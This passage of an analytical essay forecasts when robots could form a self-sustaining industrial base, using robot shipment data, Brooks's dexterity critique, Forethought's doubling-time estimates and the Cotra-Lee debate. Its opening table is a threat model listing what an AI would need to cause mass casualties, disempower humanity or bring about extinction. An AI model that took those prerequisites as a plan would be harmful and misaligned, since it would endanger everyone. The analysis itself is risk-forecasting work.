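The table applies these arguments to the scale of harm. "Shown" means that a real event involving software reached that level. "Argued" means that people have given reasons but no such event has happened, and "speculative" means that the answer depends mostly on guesses about future systems. "Used" in the first row means only that the known case involved something, since an event can prove that a thing is unnecessary but not that it is necessary.

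The evidence for the first row is the Therac-25 accidents. The evidence for the next two levels is weaker, because the Triton attack killed nobody and the Ukrainian blackouts were far too short to count as a collapse of essential services. Extinction has two rows because an AI that kills everyone and then stops running needs less than one that keeps running afterward.

| Level of harm | Changed hardware | Control of existing hardware | Human helpers | Autonomous hardware base |
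|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | No (shown) | Used (shown) | Only the usual operator (shown) | No (shown) |
| Mass-casualty event | No, if dangerous equipment is within reach (argued) | Yes, unless people carry out the attack (argued) | Yes for a disease, no for sabotage over a network (argued) | No (argued) |
| Collapse of essential services | No (argued) | Yes (argued) | No, though insiders would make it easier (argued) | No (argued) |
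| Disempowerment | Perhaps not (speculative) | Yes, at least of computers and communications (argued) | Yes, until robots can do all the work (argued) | No, as long as enough people comply (argued) |
| Extinction, and the machines stop too | Probably, such as new weapons or chemical plants (argued) | Yes (argued) | Yes, unless capable robots exist (argued) | No, but for a disease the AI must run long enough to reach survivors (argued) |
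| Extinction, and the machines carry on | Yes, unless robots are already widespread (argued) | Yes (argued) | Yes, until the base is complete (argued) | Yes (argued), unless the AI can build one later from salvage (speculative) |

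## How soon could a self-sustaining machine system exist?

Forecasts of when an autonomous hardware base could exist range from less than ten years to never. They depend mainly on when robots can first do all the physical work and how fast their numbers can then grow.

### Robots in use

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Companies installed just over 600,000 that year, but the total grew by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 older robots must have gone out of use. These figures give a b of about 0.13 and a d of about 0.04 in the population equation for self-sustaining systems, although human workers did much of the building. The federation forecasts that yearly installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026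 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year.

An industrial robot typically does one job in one place, such as welding car doors. Humanoid robots matter more to the forecasts because they could in principle use the same doors, tools and machines as people. Estimates of their number vary widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first count, which leaves out consumer and military models. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives a higher figure for Chinese makers alone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three estimates for early 2026, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) adds a fourth. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives the latest total.

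| Period | Who counted | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | About 7,000 sold |
| 2025 | Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | 14,400 from China, which implies about 18,000 worldwide |
| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
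| January to June 2026 | A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 from China |
| January to September 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Over 38,000 |

All the estimates for 2026 imply very fast growth. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of the year was close to four times the figure for a year earlier, and IDC's was more than five times. At those rates, shipments double every five or six months. But Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the whole year looks too high, unless the bank counts more kinds of robot. To reach it, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months, more than three times what Counterpoint counted in the previous three.

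Many of these robots do little useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) describes a shift towards industry in early 2026, but most of the growth between July and September came from theme parks, shops and other public places. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that one Chinese theme park group expects to have about 1,000 humanoids by the end of the year. Some humanoids load machines and assemble parts in factories, but a Counterpoint analyst still classes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

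Shipments are a poor measure of ability, since a robot that greets visitors counts the same as one that could rebuild a pump. A better measure would be the number of hours a robot works before a person has to step in. AgiBot, the largest maker, has proposed its own unit of useful robot work, but someone outside the company needs to check it. The most demanding everyday use so far may be in Chinese pharmacies, where humanoids from the company Galbot have gone from trials to daily operation. Running around the clock in a shop exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* also lists reliability and efficiency as unproven in humanoids.

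### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, thinks the money going into today's humanoids will not make them good with their hands. He published his case in September 2025 in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, which Edwards (2025) summarises in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*. Developers hope that robots will learn by watching videos of people at work, but a video does not record force or touch. A film of a hand lifting an egg looks much the same whether the grip is gentle or about to crack the shell.

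People rely heavily on touch for such tasks. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, according to Brooks (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier understood Brooks to mean that engineers lack even the sensors to collect the right training data.

One reply is that a robot need not feel things the way a person does. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but laser and radar sensors make up for it, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Makers are also adding more touch sensors. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new hand from AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, that can sense touch over its whole surface. If the description is accurate, it weakens the claim that the sensors are missing. The hand would still have to learn to use the signals,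 but thousands of such hands at work would produce the touch data that videos lack.

Lee suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could work around the problem by redesigning machines with bigger knobs. This would work well for valves and switches, though not for delicate repairs inside a chipmaking machine. Brooks's claim is also limited to today's designs. He expects plenty of humanoids fifteen years from now, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. His argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that rely on current robots than against those that allow time for new ones.

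Brooks also doubts that robots will become cheap as quickly as computers did. Engineers made chips cheaper by making their parts smaller, but a machine that lifts real loads cannot keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that robots might be four times larger than necessary, in which case their price might eventually fall to a quarter.

### Forethought's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if robots could build more robots, which would then build still more. They expect this to start after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and quickly become much more capable. Physical work would follow because it is more varied, data about it are expensive to collect, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes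 to train.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI uses the recordings to advise each person, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first two factors come from studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. The third is based on the assumption that many people will switch to manual work after AI takes over their desk jobs. Multiplying the factors may count some of the gain twice, since the best firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers. This stage requires no new robots, but the AI still depends on people as much as before.

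In the second stage, robots gradually take over the manual work. People keep the tasks they are especially good at until robots surpass them at those too. The factories can then reproduce without human labour, but only as a group. The machines make parts for one another, and together they can make everything the group contains. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies. Later designs would not have to fit machines built for people.

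The third stage uses very small machines. Small things can build copies of themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest from these examples that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. Insects can multiply that fast with simple brains, but this does not prove that anyone could engineer a machine that multiplies at that speed and also makes steel and chips.

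### A doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar think that at the start of the second stage, the number of robots might double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and machines. If all of that output had been new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they expect very capable AI managers to raise productivity two- to fourfold.

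The other method imagines humanoid robots that do any manual job as well as a person. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robots work day and night, which triples their output, and AI directs them twice as well as the average worker directs himself:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

A robot that costs $100,000 would therefore pay for itself in about five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to one to two years, because a growing robot population would need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human planning and design work that accounts for part of a robot's price.

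Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that raw materials will not run short, and they accept that people might choose to slow the process down. The first method covers only manufacturing, but a self-sustaining system would also have to double its mines, power stations and roads. If these produce less per year relative to their cost than manufacturing does, the whole system would double more slowly.

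Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Their appendix ends with a slower estimate of "a few years" per doubling. They also say that one kind of equipment might improve more slowly than the rest and slow everything else down.

For comparison, they note that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. But people built those robots, and companies bought only as many as they could use profitably, so the doubling time depended on demand as well as on how fast factories could make them. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high. No one has measured how fast robots can build robots without people, because none yet do.

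### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose that 10,000 robots can do every physical job the system needs, and that the system needs 100 million of them. The number of doublings required is:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3

Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 years if the number doubles every year, or 80 years if it doubles every six years. These years count from when the first 10,000 robots can do the whole job. The 38,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 do not qualify, because nobody has shown that they can run a mine or repair a power station without help. The table gives the year the system would reach 100 million robots for two possible starting dates.

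| First 10,000 fully capable robots | One year per doubling | Two years per doubling | Six years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2043 | 2057 | 2110 |
| 2050 | 2063 | 2077 | 2130 |

If robots double every year, a 20-year delay in building the first capable ones would affect the timeline more than the whole period of growth. Needing ten times as many robots would add only 3.3 doublings, or about 3.3 years.

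The doubling time might also shrink as makers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double one to five times before robots cost half as much to build and so multiplied twice as fast. Suppose halving the cost takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. The system then reaches 100 million in under six years.

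Brooks's limit on prices hardly changes this result. If costs can fall only to a quarter of their starting level, the doubling time stops shrinking at three months, and the process still takes about six years and four months. His argument about hands could make a much bigger difference, because if he is right, the first capable robots could arrive decades later.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

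In June 2026, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was "more likely than not within 10 years" and could well come sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen. That median is well below the century or more that Yamakawa estimated from his language models' ratings.

Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Even if there were 10,000 robots at the start, reaching 100 million in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is close to Forethought's estimate and not especially slow. On the simplest reading, his median of 50 years therefore puts the prototype 30 to 40 years away.

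Cotra expects capable robots much sooner because she suspects that humanoids are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Lee would not be surprised if the brains were ready within ten years, but he doubts that the bodies will be. This difference greatly affects the arithmetic, because existing robots can receive new software, while new hands have to be made in a factory. Suppose a million humanoids exist at the end of 2030 and an update makes them all fully capable. Reaching 100 million would then take only 6.6 doublings, or one about every ten months to meet Cotra's ten-year date. If the hands were inadequate, all million robots would need new ones first.

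Cotra also expects AI itself to improve very quickly. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AI will be barely able to do AI research on its own within a couple of years, and that people will hinder that research about three years later. The resulting systems could learn to operate robots or make chips from far less data than current ones need. Most of the remaining work would be building robots and putting AI in charge of them. Her hardware forecast therefore depends heavily on her software forecast, and a reader who doubts the software forecast has good reason to expect a longer wait.

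Lee's doubts come partly from seeing robots that have not become common. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still have no delivery robots. Lee was not sure why, but he suspected low profits and the cost of making the robots reliable and repairing them.

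Repairs could also prevent a robot population from growing. Suppose each robot works 100 hours between breakdowns. If a repair takes 5 hours of robot work, including making the new parts, the robots spend 5 percent of their time on repairs. If it takes 50 hours, they spend half their time, and if it takes 100, they have no time to build anything. Lee gave the example of an elbow motor that wears out after a week, and pointed out that a human body can work for decades. Companies would not buy many robots that broke down so often, so makers would gain little of the experience that brings costs down.

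The last few percent of tasks may take longest to automate. According to Lee, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 percent of cases ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. A robot that meets 1,000 situations a day would fail ten times a day at 99 percent and once every ten days at 99.99 percent. Companies will also have little reason to pay for that improvement if Lee is right that a person can handle the remaining cases more cheaply.

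Cotra thinks robots could become general-purpose in the same way software did. Programmers first wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but later models learned to code, write essays and hold conversations at about the same time, from one broad training process. The comparison supports her view but is incomplete, because those models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and robots have no equivalent record of how physical tasks feel.

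Some of the gap comes from technology that does not exist yet. Cotra thinks AI systems much smarter than people might skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She says it is hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough clever AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy. Factories also cannot make anything like human skin, which heals after a cut. Neither has direct evidence about how fast a superhuman AI could invent such machines, so this part of the disagreement is the hardest to settle in advance.

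### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | What Cotra would conclude | What Lee would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Fast growth would support her forecast for the robot route | A rapid rise would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots are mediocre |
| Hands | Steady improvement would support her forecast; she wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great hand | Better hands would help, but cheap and reliable robots could partly make up for poor ones |
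| Cost and repair | She did not single these out | Faster progress than he expects would bring his date forward |
| Robot software | No progress would push her date back for the robot route | He mostly agrees |
| Automation of chip factories and power plants | Robots of any kind should take over more tasks | Progress with few humanoids would mean people remain essential |

Shipment numbers for 2026 favor Cotra's view. Shipments have grown several times over in a year, which looks like the rapid rise that Lee said would count against him. But Lee is mainly interested in whether humanoids can replace workers, and a theme park may buy robots because visitors enjoy looking at them. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, electronics and car-parts companies in the first half of 2027. Repeat orders from those companies would be much stronger evidence against Lee, because a factory that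 has already paid for a year of repairs is unlikely to buy more robots unless they are worth the cost.
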